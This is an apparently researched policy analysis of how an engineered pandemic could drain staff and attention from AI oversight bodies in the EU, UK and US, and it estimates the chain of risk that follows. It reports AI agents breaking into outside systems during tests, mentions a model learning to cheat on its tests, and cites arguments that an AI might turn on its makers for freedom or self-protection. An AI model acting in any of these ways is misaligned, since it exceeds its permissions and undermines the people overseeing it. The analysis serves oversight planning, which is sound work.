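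The office used its powers within a month. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of formal requests for information. The first asked developers, including some of the most advanced, about safety, security and outside evaluation. The second went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. By October the Commission was reviewing replies and could call on a scientific panel of 60 experts, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The unit has roughly one person for each of the 30-plus companies in the second group, though other parts of the AI Office may handle the questions about training data.

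### Britain's AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside a government department and has no regulatory powers. In mid-2026 it listed more than 100 technical staff. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million for it in October.

AISI needs companies' permission to test their models. In September, AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* cited a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. A letter published by UK Parliament asked the government whether voluntary commitments were still enough after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, in July. Labour's 2024 manifesto had promised binding rules for the most powerful models. But when Prime Minister Andy Burnham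 set out his plans on 30 November 2026, he asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with evaluation, according to 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*.

### The American testing centre

The US equivalent, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is much weaker. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation until 2026, when President Trump told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

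La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press report from November, puts the centre's funding at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget. If a specialist costs $300,000 a year, including overheads, this funding would pay for about 33 people and leave nothing for computing. The centre has no permanent leader, so the head of NIST also acts as its director. Companies share their models with the centre voluntarily.

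### The accord, state laws and private evaluators

In September 2026 six companies signed a voluntary White House accord on monitoring their own models. Officials met them on 3 December to set dates, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by then. As of November, the administration had not said how it would monitor the accord.

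State law is firmer but narrower. Since January 2026, California has required large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Developers must describe how they use outside assessors, but they don't have to hire an auditor. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and assigns oversight to a new office inside the state's financial regulator.

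Private evaluators, such as the non-profit METR, test models by agreement with the developers. They may know more about the newest systems than most governments do, but La Nación notes that the companies can limit the evaluators' access and do without their evaluations.

### Work that waits for leaders

European developers must document their models, assess risks and report serious incidents even if ministers are not paying attention. The AI Office can also send requests without a vote. But the AI Act sets no minimum number of evaluations, so the office could do none for a year without breaking the law. Evaluations also have no due dates, so auditors could not count late ones as they did with nursing home surveys.

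Much European work is also unfinished. A ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual images began to apply on 2 December, but its guidelines were still a draft, open for comment until 8 January 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). If officials set the draft aside for a year, the ban would still apply, but it would be less clear what it covers.

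In Britain, AISI could keep testing under its existing arrangements. New policy depends much more on the Prime Minister, who will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI and wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's presidency in 2027. The leaders' summit isn't until November of that year.

Two precedents from 2020 suggest what a pandemic would do to that plan. Britain was due to host the UN climate conference in Glasgow that November, and governments postponed it by a year. The G20 leaders met by video, but they spent an extra summit in March and much of the regular one in November on the pandemic. The G20 is the closer precedent because its presidency passes to another country every year. Britain could hold its summit on schedule and still lose the compact, unless the next host took it up.

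American AI policy demands the most time from leaders. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads Trump's Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates federal AI policy. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists the vice-president and the treasury secretary among its members, and ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* adds the Pentagon's technology chief, the head of the Federal Trade Commission and the director of the federal personnel office.

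Nearly all of these people would have an urgent job in a pandemic. In 2020 the vice-president led the coronavirus task force and the treasury secretary negotiated the economic rescue. In 2021 the intelligence agencies spent 90 days reviewing the virus's origins. If the pathogen were engineered, finding out who made it would be among Clayton's first tasks. The companies' January deadlines would still stand, but senior officials might all be too busy to check whether the companies had met them.

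### Who would be called away

The people most at risk of reassignment are those who test whether AI models could help someone make a biological weapon. They are among the few who understand both pathogens and AI systems. *Budget Bytes*, from the technology trade body techUK, calls AI biosecurity a very specific field that needs specialised technical talent. After an engineered outbreak, governments would want these people to find out whether a model had helped the attackers and to use AI to search for treatments.

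Losing a small share of staff could end a whole type of testing. Suppose that 15 of AISI's 100 technical staff test for chemical and biological risks and all of them move to the emergency. The institute would keep the other 85 but could no longer check new models for the danger that had just become most urgent. Its cyber and loss-of-control teams could not easily fill in, because they would not know which answers about a virus are correct. The government would have a strong reason to keep some of the 15 at their desks, since testing models for biological risk would itself be emergency work after a biological attack. Tests for other dangers would have a weaker claim on staff and money.

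Other AI specialists might also be moved to pandemic work. In 2020 the National Health Service used AI and data companies, including Faculty and Palantir, to build its COVID-19 data store. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that AISI also works with Britain's national security agencies, so the government could easily find its staff. In mid-2026 AISI's chief technology officer was also AI adviser to the Prime Minister, who would probably want more of that person's time in a pandemic.

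Britain is building an AI Biosecurity Lab that might absorb part of the demand. HM Treasury's package includes £100 million for the lab, which will use AI to detect and track biological threats, and £65 million for biosurveillance and medical countermeasures. If fully staffed, the lab could take on emergency work without borrowing staff from AISI. But it will be new in 2027, and if it were still half-staffed, it would be more likely to recruit from AISI.

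The parent bodies of the other two testing teams have also done pandemic work. The Commission department that contains the AI Office helped countries connect their contact-tracing apps in 2020. NIST made reference material that laboratories used to check their coronavirus tests. Neither task needed experts in frontier models, so these precedents are weaker than the reassignment of English food inspectors, who had the skills to trace contacts. But losing six people would matter more to a unit of 36 than to most of the agencies that auditors studied after COVID-19.

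AI developers send their reports of critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, which also coordinates the state's response to disasters, as it did for COVID-19. During another pandemic, the reports would keep arriving, but the office would have much less time to read them.

### What needs physical access

Most tests of AI models are remote. DualChem, for example, is a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI developed with CAISSI to measure how much models help with potentially harmful work. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reported in October that Scale had run it on about 30 frontier models. The top models answered about 67% of the questions correctly, and models usually responded even when they recognised that a question could have a harmful use. A lockdown would not prevent a test like this, as long as the experts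 who write and review the questions were still available.

Three kinds of work do need people in particular places. Some studies ask volunteers to attempt laboratory procedures with a model's help, and many laboratories closed in the spring of 2020. Officials usually have to read classified material in secure rooms. The AI Act also requires developers of the riskiest models to protect the models and their physical infrastructure. Documents can show what protection a company has planned, but an inspector may have to visit to check that it is in place.

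Remote testing also leaves the company in control of what an evaluator sees. FDA investigators had the same problem when they inspected factories by video. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies the evaluation of AI agents, told the Associated Press that checking only an agent's final answer can miss a serious mistake. An evaluator needs to see every step the agent took. The developer usually holds those logs, so access to AI systems depends more on legal and commercial terms than on travel.

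### Duties that governments or companies could drop

An EU law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the obligations for high-risk AI six days before the first of them were due to apply. Those for uses such as recruitment moved from 2 August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI in products such as medical devices moved from August 2027 to August 2028. Lawmakers left in place the duties on general-purpose models, which already applied. In a pandemic they would probably find it easier to postpone the future duties again than to suspend existing ones, especially if hospitals wanted to use new AI systems.

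A regulator can refuse to delay enforcement during a pandemic. In March 2020 dozens of trade associations asked California's attorney general to delay enforcing a new consumer privacy law because of COVID-19. He kept to the planned date of 1 July. The governor can suspend regulatory statutes that hinder the response to an emergency, but it would be hard to argue that a requirement to report AI incidents within 15 days does so.

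Voluntary arrangements are much easier to drop, because nobody has to amend a law if a company stops giving AISI its models or misses a date in the White House accord. A pandemic would also make governments more dependent on the companies they are checking. OpenAI and Anthropic are among the partners supporting Britain's new biosecurity lab, with up to £200 million in credits for using their models. Ministers who needed those models to design a vaccine would have less leverage to insist on a test before the next release.

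### Interruptions in 2025 and 2026

CAISSI has already lost leaders and staff without a pandemic. In April 2026 its director lost the job within days of starting, and the next one resigned after a few months. By August, Congress was asking why the centre had stopped publishing its safety reports on particular AI systems. In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

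This is evidence of fragility more than of crowding out, because the three officials were moving to other AI work rather than to an outside emergency. Some critics fear that the White House will soften the centre's findings, while others think that being closer to the president could bring it more money. A plan to move three people made national news, which suggests that the centre has few senior staff.

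The federal shutdown of October and November 2025 is a closer analogy to a pandemic, because it interrupted agencies for reasons unrelated to their work. CAISI depends on an annual budget, while the FDA's drug inspectors could draw on industry fees. CAISI's testers were therefore more exposed to the shutdown, except where the Commerce Department could classify their work as protecting life or property. It is unclear how much testing the centre lost. A short stoppage would in any case be weak evidence about the effects of a crisis that occupied specialists for two years.

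The official reasons for Europe's postponement were different. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that technical standards were late and countries had been slow to set up their national authorities. The postponement still shows that the EU lacked the capacity to apply its rules for high-risk systems before any emergency, as it did with the medical device rules in 2020.

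Cybersecurity is the clearest candidate for work competing with AI oversight in late 2026. On 22 October governments and companies around the world shut down websites after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. In November an attack took services at Britain's work and pensions ministry offline. Burnham said the attack had used AI tools, and ordered an urgent investigation and a review of every department's cyber defences. Those tasks need some of the same specialists as AI testing, but there is no sign that they delayed any AI rule. If anything they helped, since Burnham announced the Cabinet committee and the G20 plan in the same week.

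### Rules written while attention is high

Attention to AI rose fast after the security incidents of mid-2026, in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside systems during tests. Burnham called it "unbelievable" how quickly the issue had gained prominence since he took office in July, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. This looks like the second stage of Downs's issue-attention cycle, when a dramatic event alarms the public and governments promise solutions.

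AI doesn't meet all of Downs's conditions. The harm does not fall mainly on a minority, and new incidents could keep the subject in the news longer than he would expect. Agreement on the need for action is also weaker than in his account. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* contrasts Burnham's plans with Trump's rejection of international guardrails. But a pandemic would take attention from AI even if the public had not grown bored with it. Downs's observation about institutions would then matter most, because what governments had already set up would be more likely to survive than what they had only promised.

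By that test, the AI Office's powers, the image ban and California's reporting duties are fairly secure. AISI's extra money is slightly less secure, because a future budget could cut it. Professional Security's *Budget comments* reports that Britain has also announced a £40 million National Agentic Security Unit to investigate incidents in which AI agents go out of control. If a pandemic began before the unit had hired its staff, the unit might exist but do little work.

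The Manchester Compact, the accord's internal standards and the international standards that AISI is preparing are the least secure, because officials are still writing them. The White House finalised the American framework for testing models before release in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so few people outside government could tell if officials stopped applying it.

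### Exposure by body and channel

The ratings below are judgements about what would happen if a pandemic as disruptive as COVID-19 began in early 2027. The last column includes companies withdrawing voluntary cooperation as well as governments relaxing rules. A question mark means the evidence is thin.

| Body | Leaders' attention taken | Staff reassigned | Physical access lost | Duties relaxed or cooperation withdrawn |
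| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Office | Medium: powers set by law, but evaluations are optional and guidelines unfinished | Medium (?): only 36 staff in the key unit, few with obvious pandemic skills | Low: works through documents and remote access | Medium: existing duties are firm, future ones easy to postpone |
| UK AI Security Institute | Medium: testing can continue, new standards need the Prime Minister | High: biological-risk testers and close links to security agencies | Medium (?): laboratory studies and classified work | High: companies share models by choice |
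| US testing centre (CAISSI) | High: no permanent head, and the White House is taking control | High: tiny budget, senior staff already moving | Low (?): question sets run remotely, classified work may not | High: voluntary testing under an unpublished framework |
| White House accord and Force | High: members have urgent pandemic jobs | Medium (?): auditors are private, but officials must check their work | Low: meetings and most audits can move online | High: no legal force |
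| California and New York laws | Low in California, medium in New York, where the office is new | High in California, where the emergency office receives reports; medium (?) in New York | Low: companies file reports electronically | Low (?): governors have emergency powers but little reason to use them here |
| Private evaluators such as METR | Low: no minister directs them | Medium (?): governments could hire their biologists but not order them to move | Low: mostly remote testing | High: developers can end access |

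## The argument from an engineered pandemic to weaker control of AI

A pandemic in early 2027 would probably take staff and attention from most of the bodies that check AI, but missed checks lead to disaster only if several other things also go wrong. Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. Somebody releases an engineered pathogen and a pandemic follows.
2. The pandemic takes up leaders' attention and regulators' staff, as COVID-19 did.
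3. AI oversight is among the work that suffers.
4. Developers keep making AI systems more capable in the meantime.
5. A dangerous system goes uncorrected that overseers would otherwise have caught.

All five have to hold, so the conclusion can't be more likely than the least likely premise.

### Earlier versions of the argument

The general idea comes from the philosopher Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice*, which distinguishes threats to humanity's survival from risk factors. An interview with Ord in the Los Angeles Review of Books describes a risk factor as something that would not end humanity but could make it much more susceptible to a threat that might. Its importance depends on how much danger it adds. As an invented example, suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 5% in normal times and 6% during a pandemic that disrupts oversight. A 10% chance of such a pandemic would then add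 0.1 percentage points to the total risk.

Kaj Sotala's *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* argues that AI risks are disjunctive, meaning that there are many ways for things to go wrong and any one of them could be enough. The argument above, by contrast, fails if any of its five premises is false. A weak premise would be a good reason to worry less about this route to disaster, but no reason to worry less about AI in general.

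*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) comes closest to the present argument. Besides the usual picture of a single decisive event, such as a superintelligent system seizing control, it describes an accumulative risk, in which smaller disruptions wear down society's ability to recover until one more shock causes a collapse. In its example, set in 2040, AI-generated propaganda, hacking, mass surveillance and job losses have already weakened many countries when a cyberattack on power grids on three continents sets off a general breakdown. Bioterrorism aided by AI is one of the background problems in the story, not the trigger.

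*Global polycrisis* (Lawrence, Homer-Dixon and colleagues, 2024) argues that a crisis begins when a fast-moving trigger combines with slow-moving stresses, and describes three ways crises in different systems can become entangled. All three could apply here. Cheap, capable AI might be a common stress that increases both biological and other dangers. A pandemic that pulled testers away from AI would be a domino effect. If less testing then made it easier for the next attacker to get help from a model, that would be a feedback.

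Only Kasirzadeh describes something like lost oversight. In the 2040 story, countries are too busy with their own emergencies to respond together, and society becomes less able to correct itself. But the story doesn't mention inspectors being moved to other jobs or tests being skipped for lack of time. The abstract of Sotala's chapter lists themes such as how an AI might gain autonomy and when it might turn on people, but not regulators' capacity. Ord's risk factors and the polycrisis framework are general enough to include a shortage of regulators, but neither depends on one. The claim that a pandemic could draw attention and staff away from AI oversight therefore rests mostly on research into crowding out.

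### How likely an engineered pandemic is

The risk that people will cause a large epidemic looks low in any one year, but AI may be raising it. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters on the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert estimated 0.3%, or 1.5% if language models gain certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Over five years, those rates imply chances of about 1.5% and 7%.

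*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimated a similar proportional increase using historical cases and a simple model. If AI gave an extra tenth of science and engineering undergraduates the skills to make a dangerous pathogen, the annual chance of a lone attacker causing an epidemic might rise from 0.1% to 0.6%. In the model, that rise equates to about 10,000 expected deaths a year, which implies roughly two million deaths per epidemic. All the forecasts in that report were highly uncertain.

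The experts' figures probably overstate the chance of the kind of pandemic the argument depends on. A human-caused epidemic could result from a laboratory accident with a natural virus, and 100,000 deaths is far fewer than COVID-19 caused. An epidemic of that size might not disrupt governments for long.

AI specialists sound much more alarmed. NDTV Profit's *AI Could Create Catastrophic Risks By 2030* reported a survey of 272 experts who gave a 21% chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 from cyberattacks and AI-enabled weapons. The survey counted losses above $100 billion as well as mass casualties, and a cyberattack could cause such losses without making anyone ill, so the two groups of experts may disagree less than they appear to.

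Most of these forecasts depend on whether AI helps people do laboratory work, and until 2026 the evidence came mainly from written tests. METR (2026) notes that by early 2025 one OpenAI model, o3, outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Nobody knew whether a beginner could use such answers to get results in a laboratory.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that tested this in the summer of 2025. The trial gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks without human guidance. About half could use the internet, and the rest could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed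 the core series of three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a benefit from AI. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rates they observed, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the trial team's own account, acknowledges that one or two lucky participants could swing the result. When the researchers pooled all five tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success in a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean AI reduced success, to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further through each procedure before they failed.

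Whether the trial is reassuring about newer models depends on why the beginners failed. If they lacked manual skill, better chatbots would help only a little. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource, which fits that explanation. But SecureBio and RAND later analysed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models often gave wrong advice, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. Newer models could make fewer such mistakes. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which would make a real project harder than the test.

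Later evidence from computer-based tests suggests that AI gives non-experts more help. Scale Labs reports that in a separate study, non-experts using AI did better than trained experts on several biosecurity benchmarks. But the laboratory trial gave reason to distrust this type of evidence.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that after the trial, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. They also predicted that the risk would be about twice as high if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold benefit from AI. The predicted increase in risk is smaller than the benefit, presumably because an attacker needs much more than laboratory skill.

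Some people are already trying to misuse AI models. Kaelber (2026), in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, cites five cases that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026, in which users hid their countries while asking its Claude model for help with enhancing pathogens or toxins. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* points out that there is no public evidence of an AI agent starting a biological weapons project by itself. For now, a person using AI is a likelier attacker than an AI agent acting alone. An engineered pandemic in the next few years is therefore unlikely but not remote, and COVID-19 offers no evidence either way.

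### How it would differ from COVID-19

Nobody has lived through an engineered pandemic, so estimates of how much government work it would displace have to start from COVID-19 and adjust.

| Feature | COVID-19 | Engineered pandemic | Likely effect on oversight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Severity | Deadly mainly to older people | Could be far worse, or could fizzle out | Wider range of outcomes, including mass staff illness |
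| Duration | About two years of disruption to inspections | Shorter with faster vaccines, longer if attackers strike again | Uncertain in both directions |
| Attribution | Origin still disputed | Governments would search urgently for an attacker | More work for intelligence and technical staff |
| Security response | Limited | Criminal investigation, perhaps military action | More of leaders' time gone |

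Severity matters because most inspectors in 2020 were healthy but under orders to stay at home. A pathogen that made many working-age people seriously ill would also stop remote work, which is how most AI testing would otherwise continue. Vaccines might arrive sooner than in 2020. Ord (2024), in *The Precipice revisited*, credits COVID-19 with spurring innovation in vaccine development, although it also exposed weak institutions.

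Finding the attacker could take years. The FBI took more than eight years to close its investigation of the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, which advises on American policy, warns that the country is still not fully ready to determine who carried out the next biological attack, according to Homeland Security Newswire. Governments would have a strong motive to keep investigating, because a state that expects to be identified may decide not to attack. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) discusses attribution partly as a deterrent for this reason.

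The security response to an engineered pandemic could do more lasting damage to other government work than the disease itself. The closest precedent is the FBI's long shift from fraud to counterterrorism after 2001. An engineered pandemic would require that kind of reorganisation on top of a COVID-style health emergency, and the same senior officials would have to handle both.

Responding to an engineered pandemic would also require the same specialists as AI oversight. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026), the biologist Steph Guerra describes starting a federal job about six months before COVID-19 and moving into biosecurity because of it. She later built up the US government's capacity to test AI models for national security risks. COVID-19 eventually brought a needed specialist into AI oversight, but only after several years. In a new pandemic, people with her background would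 be among the first whom governments moved from AI oversight to the pandemic response.

The claim that an engineered pandemic would absorb attention and staff is therefore the best supported of the five. It would be wrong mainly if the outbreak were small.

### Whether AI would gain attention or lose it

A serious objection to the claim that AI oversight would suffer is that AI would become part of the crisis if investigators found that a chatbot had helped the attackers. Ministers would want to know which model it was, who had tested it and why the tests had failed. AI safety could then gain as much attention as German energy policy did after Fukushima, and perhaps more, since the attack would have killed people in the ministers' own countries.

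For this to happen, somebody has to connect AI to the attack while governments are still deciding how to assign their staff. That could take less time than identifying the attacker, because AI companies keep records of conversations, and Anthropic found its five cases by monitoring its own users. But an attacker who ran a downloaded model on a private computer would leave the developer no records. Suspicion alone might make AI a political issue, though it would be less useful for deciding what to regulate.

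Even if AI did get the blame, the new attention might go to misuse, where a person uses a working system to do harm, rather than to misalignment. Identity checks on customers, filters on biology questions and screening of DNA orders make misuse harder, but they would not detect misalignment, such as a programming system that had learned to cheat on its tests.

British spending already favours biosecurity, even without an attack. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* puts the national programme for AI and biosecurity at £165 million, more than the AI Security Institute's latest funding increase, although the institute tests models for every kind of danger. Yet the experts in the NDTV Profit survey thought a catastrophe by 2030 was about equally likely to come from AI systems with dangerous capabilities (21.5%) as from cyberattacks and AI-enabled weapons (21%).

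Kasirzadeh calls the wider version of this the risk fragmentation problem. Different groups of experts write separate frameworks for social, catastrophic and existential risks, and dangers can build up unnoticed in the gaps between them. A law written in the months after an attack would probably define AI risk as biological risk, because legislators would have little time to consider other risks.

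However, biosecurity safeguards and control of misaligned AI partly overlap. Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, observe that it is hard to build biosecurity safeguards without knowing how some AI systems will act. A regulator with the power to test a model before release, read its logs and stop its sale could use those powers against misaligned systems too. If governments responded to an attack by creating such a regulator, the pandemic might leave AI under better control than before.

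But the regulator would take time to build, and the staff would leave at once. Work on COVID-19 tests left reviewers at the FDA's device centre little time for other products, and AI testers could similarly end up doing more work on biological misuse and less on everything else.

Whether AI oversight as a whole would suffer therefore depends on whether people blame AI for the pandemic. If they don't, oversight would probably fare about as badly as other fields remote from the crisis. If they do, total spending on it might rise, but testing for misalignment would probably still shrink for the first year or two.

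### What AI developers would do in the meantime

Researchers often measure AI progress by the length of task that a system can complete at a given success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would take. Anthropic and the AI Security Institute both estimated in mid-2026 that this length was doubling about every four months. METR's estimates of the doubling time range from about three months since 2024 to about seven months since 2019.

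Suppose that when a pandemic begins, the best AI system can manage a task of 16 hours, or two working days, and that outside testing stops completely. If this task length doubles every four months, it will double three times during a 12-month lapse, so when testing resumes, the best system will manage tasks of about three working weeks. During a 24-month lapse it will double six times, to about half a working year.

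| Doubling time | Growth in task length over 12 months | Growth over 24 months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 months | 16 times | 256 times |
| 4 months | 8 times | 64 times |
| 7 months | 3.3 times | 11 times |
| 8 months (four-month pace, halved by the pandemic) | 2.8 times | 8 times |

The doubling time matters more than anything else in the table. Growth over 24 months is 32 times greater at the fastest pace than at the slowest. METR warned in 2026 that its tasks had become too short to measure the newest models reliably, so even the current pace is uncertain. It could also slow for reasons unrelated to a pandemic.

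COVID-19 did not obviously slow AI research. OpenAI published GPT-3, the predecessor of the model behind ChatGPT, in May 2020, during the first wave. Most of the work can be done from home, and in 2026 AI systems themselves write much of the code. But developers now rely on enormous data centres and a steady supply of advanced chips, so a pandemic that closed chip factories or stopped construction would affect them more than COVID-19 did. Governments might also take over computing power for vaccine research. A reasonable guess is that a severe pandemic would halve the pace, which would still leave an eightfold increase after two years.

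A pandemic could also push AI into wider use. Hospitals and offices with sick staff would have reason to automate, and officials might waive testing requirements to let them, much as the EU postponed its medical device rules in 2020. The danger could then grow even if the models stopped improving, because more people would depend on systems that nobody had tested properly.

Longer tasks make a system's faults harder to notice, though they do not by themselves make it misaligned. A system that works alone for weeks takes far more unsupervised steps than one that works for two days. Overseers could make up for some of the lost staff by using better AI tools to check those steps, provided the tools did not have the same faults.

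The example exaggerates the problem in one respect, because testing would rarely stop completely. Testers who normally examined each leading model every four months would already fall one doubling behind between tests. With half their staff, they could test every model less thoroughly or test half as many, and would probably fall one or two more doublings behind. That AI would keep advancing is still one of the argument's safer premises, because it only requires development to slow less than oversight does.

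### Whether overseers would have caught the fault

The last premise is the hardest to support because it combines several claims. It requires that a dangerous system appear during the pandemic, that normal oversight would have found the danger, that someone would have had the power and the will to act on it, and that nobody else, including the developer's own safety staff, caught it.

Checks missed during a pandemic matter only if they would have worked, and recent experience gives reason to doubt that they would have. The security incidents of mid-2026 happened without a pandemic to distract anyone, and much AI oversight is still voluntary. Even inspectors with legal powers can find a problem and fail to get it fixed in time, as happened at the infant formula plant in Michigan.

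The weaker AI oversight is today, the less harm a pandemic could do by disrupting it. If the AI Office becomes skilled at finding faults and forcing companies to correct them, a pandemic in 2030 would reduce safety much more than one in 2027. But the years in which testers learn their methods may be the most valuable, and an interruption in 2027 could leave them less capable in 2030.

Besides catching faults, oversight can discourage risk-taking. Like the savings banks without examiners, an AI developer that expected no serious questions for a year might take more risks. It might shorten its own safety tests and miss a fault it would otherwise have found. AI companies may behave better than savings banks, since a public failure could lose them customers and bring strict laws, but they are also racing one another.

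The system would not need enough power to take over the world. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, suggests that an AI might turn against its makers merely to gain more freedom to act, or to protect itself from more powerful AIs. Sotala uses the term "major strategic advantage" for enough power to pose a catastrophic risk to society, which is much less than world domination would require. During a pandemic, even less power might be enough, because hospitals, police and governments would already be short-staffed.

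The full chain is unlikely. Assume, for illustration, that each of the last four premises has a 50% chance of holding if the ones before it do. Starting from the experts' five-year range of 1.5% to 7%, the full sequence then has a probability of about 0.1% to 0.5%. A 50% chance is probably too low for the pandemic's effect on staff and too high for the claim that overseers would have caught the system. Even a small probability deserves some attention if the harm could be permanent, but precautions that also help against ordinary faults and staff shortages are easier to justify than ones that help only in this scenario.

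### How much capacity a pandemic would take

COVID-19 is good evidence that a large pandemic absorbs attention and staff. It is also some evidence that AI oversight would suffer, because remote work let regulators keep working when borders closed but didn't stop them from being reassigned. That comparison is imperfect, since no regulator in 2020 was overseeing the suspected cause of the crisis. COVID-19 doesn't show how likely an attack is or how fast AI will advance. Its only evidence on whether overseers would have prevented a disaster comes from comparisons with factories and banks.

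The regulators' records allow a rough estimate of the capacity lost. Capacity was between 35% and 56% below normal at English councils in autumn 2020, at OSHA in fiscal 2020 and among the FDA's drug inspectors in fiscal 2021 (counting remote reviews), while the nuclear regulator lost very little. Two years later OSHA had nearly recovered, but the FDA was still about 30% short.

AI testing needs less travel than most of these, but it depends on fewer people. AI oversight could plausibly lose 15% to 50% of its normal work in the first year, 10% to 40% in the second and up to 30% in the third, for a total of three to fourteen months of normal work. At a doubling every four months, AI systems would double roughly one to three and a half times in that period.

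The loss could be larger if measured against the testing bodies' plans. A body that planned to double its staff steadily over a year, but had to freeze hiring instead, would lose a third of that year's planned work even if nobody left. An engineered pandemic would probably also affect some kinds of testing more than others. Testing for biological misuse might lose nothing or even grow, while for misalignment testing a loss in the upper half of the range seems more likely.
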